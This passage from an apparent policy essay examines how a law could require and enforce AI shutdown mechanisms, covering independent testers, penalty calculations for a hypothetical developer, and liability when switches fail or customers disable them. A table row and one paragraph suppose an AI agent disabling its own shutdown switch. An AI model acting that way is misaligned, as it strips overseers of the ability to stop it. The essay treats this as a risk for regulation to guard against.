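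California's report suggests two remedies: revoking the licence of a tester that loses its independence or expertise, and having officials assign testers to developers instead of letting developers choose. Assigning testers looks more effective, because it removes most of their reason to please the client. A shutdown test also leaves less room for favouritism than a general judgment about whether a model is safe. A friendly tester can't easily report a two-hour stop as a 15-minute one, though it could choose an easy drill. The state should therefore write the drill, or at least choose when it happens.

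The report also proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. For a shutdown mechanism, this could be as useful as another audit, because a contractor may well be the first to know that nobody is covering the night shift.

Licensed testers will not be available immediately. California enacted the framework for them in September 2026, but its Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the application requirements, and Stan gives 2028 as the date for certifying them. If legislators pass a shutdown duty as quickly as Newsom wants, it could begin well before then. In the meantime, state officials could observe developers' own drills and collect the records.

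In November OpenAI gave four outside evaluators, including METR, access to its internal models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The work announced so far covers alignment (whether models behave as intended), monitoring and other safeguards. Nobody has announced a timed shutdown, although the evaluators will have much of the access needed to run one.

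### When the switch fails or a customer turns it off

A law that punishes the lack of a shutdown mechanism also has to deal with mechanisms that exist but do not work, and experience in finance, phones and machinery suggests ways to do so.

| What happened | Has the developer broken the duty? |
|---|---|
| The switch passed its last test, and staff quickly found and repaired a new fault | No |
| The switch takes two hours and the limit is 15 minutes | Yes |
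| The switch fails in an emergency, and nobody had tested it for months | Yes |
| The switch works, but staff see the alarm and decide not to use it | No, though they may have been negligent |
| An agent disables the switch | Yes, if the developer left it within the agent's reach |
| A customer disables its own stop control | No, if the developer can still stop the model |

If a switch goes untested, it is difficult to establish when the violation began. Knight's violation was easy to date because the controls had never existed, but there may be no record of when a working switch broke. The law could presume that the switch had been broken since its last successful test, unless the developer proved otherwise.

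Suppose Larkfield's switch fails on 20 March. With the House bill's maximum penalty, and a last successful test on 1 March, Larkfield could owe:

19 days × $2 million a day = $38 million

If it had last tested the switch on the previous 1 September, the maximum would be:

200 days × $2 million a day = $400 million

Frequent testing would then limit both the danger and Larkfield's liability. The law should also not punish companies for finding faults. If every failed drill led to a fine, Larkfield would choose drills it was sure to pass. The model clause avoids this by excusing a developer that tests regularly and deals with new faults promptly.

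The phone law would be too lenient a model for cases where an agent disables its shutdown switch. It is fair to shops, which can't be expected to know about every flaw in a phone's software, but Larkfield designs both the agent and the switch. An agent that interferes with its own shutdown is also one of the emergencies the shutdown law exists for. Larkfield should pay a fine if the agent's ordinary credentials also opened the shutdown system, but a low fine or none would be reasonable if Larkfield kept the switch on separate machines and the agent got in through a flaw that nobody knew about.

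Customers sometimes disable safety devices because they are inconvenient. In a 2006 survey, Germany's accident insurers estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, at least some of the time. European machinery law requires manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse, which includes making safety devices hard to bypass, and requires employers to keep those devices working.

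An AI law could divide responsibility in a similar way. If Larkfield's customer turns off the control that stops its own agents, perhaps because false alarms keep interrupting work, the customer should answer for that. Larkfield should make the control hard to disable by accident and should know when somebody has disabled it. But a customer should not be able to opt out of Larkfield's own power to stop the model, because doing so would put Moss at risk, whereas a phone owner who turns off the lock mainly risks losing a phone.

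The same problem can arise through a contract. A bank might insist that Larkfield never suspend its service without a week's notice, or might run the model on its own servers, where Larkfield has no access. Legislators could make the notice requirement unenforceable in an emergency. If the bank runs the model itself, only the bank can stop it, so the bank should be required to have a way to do so and to pass the same drill.
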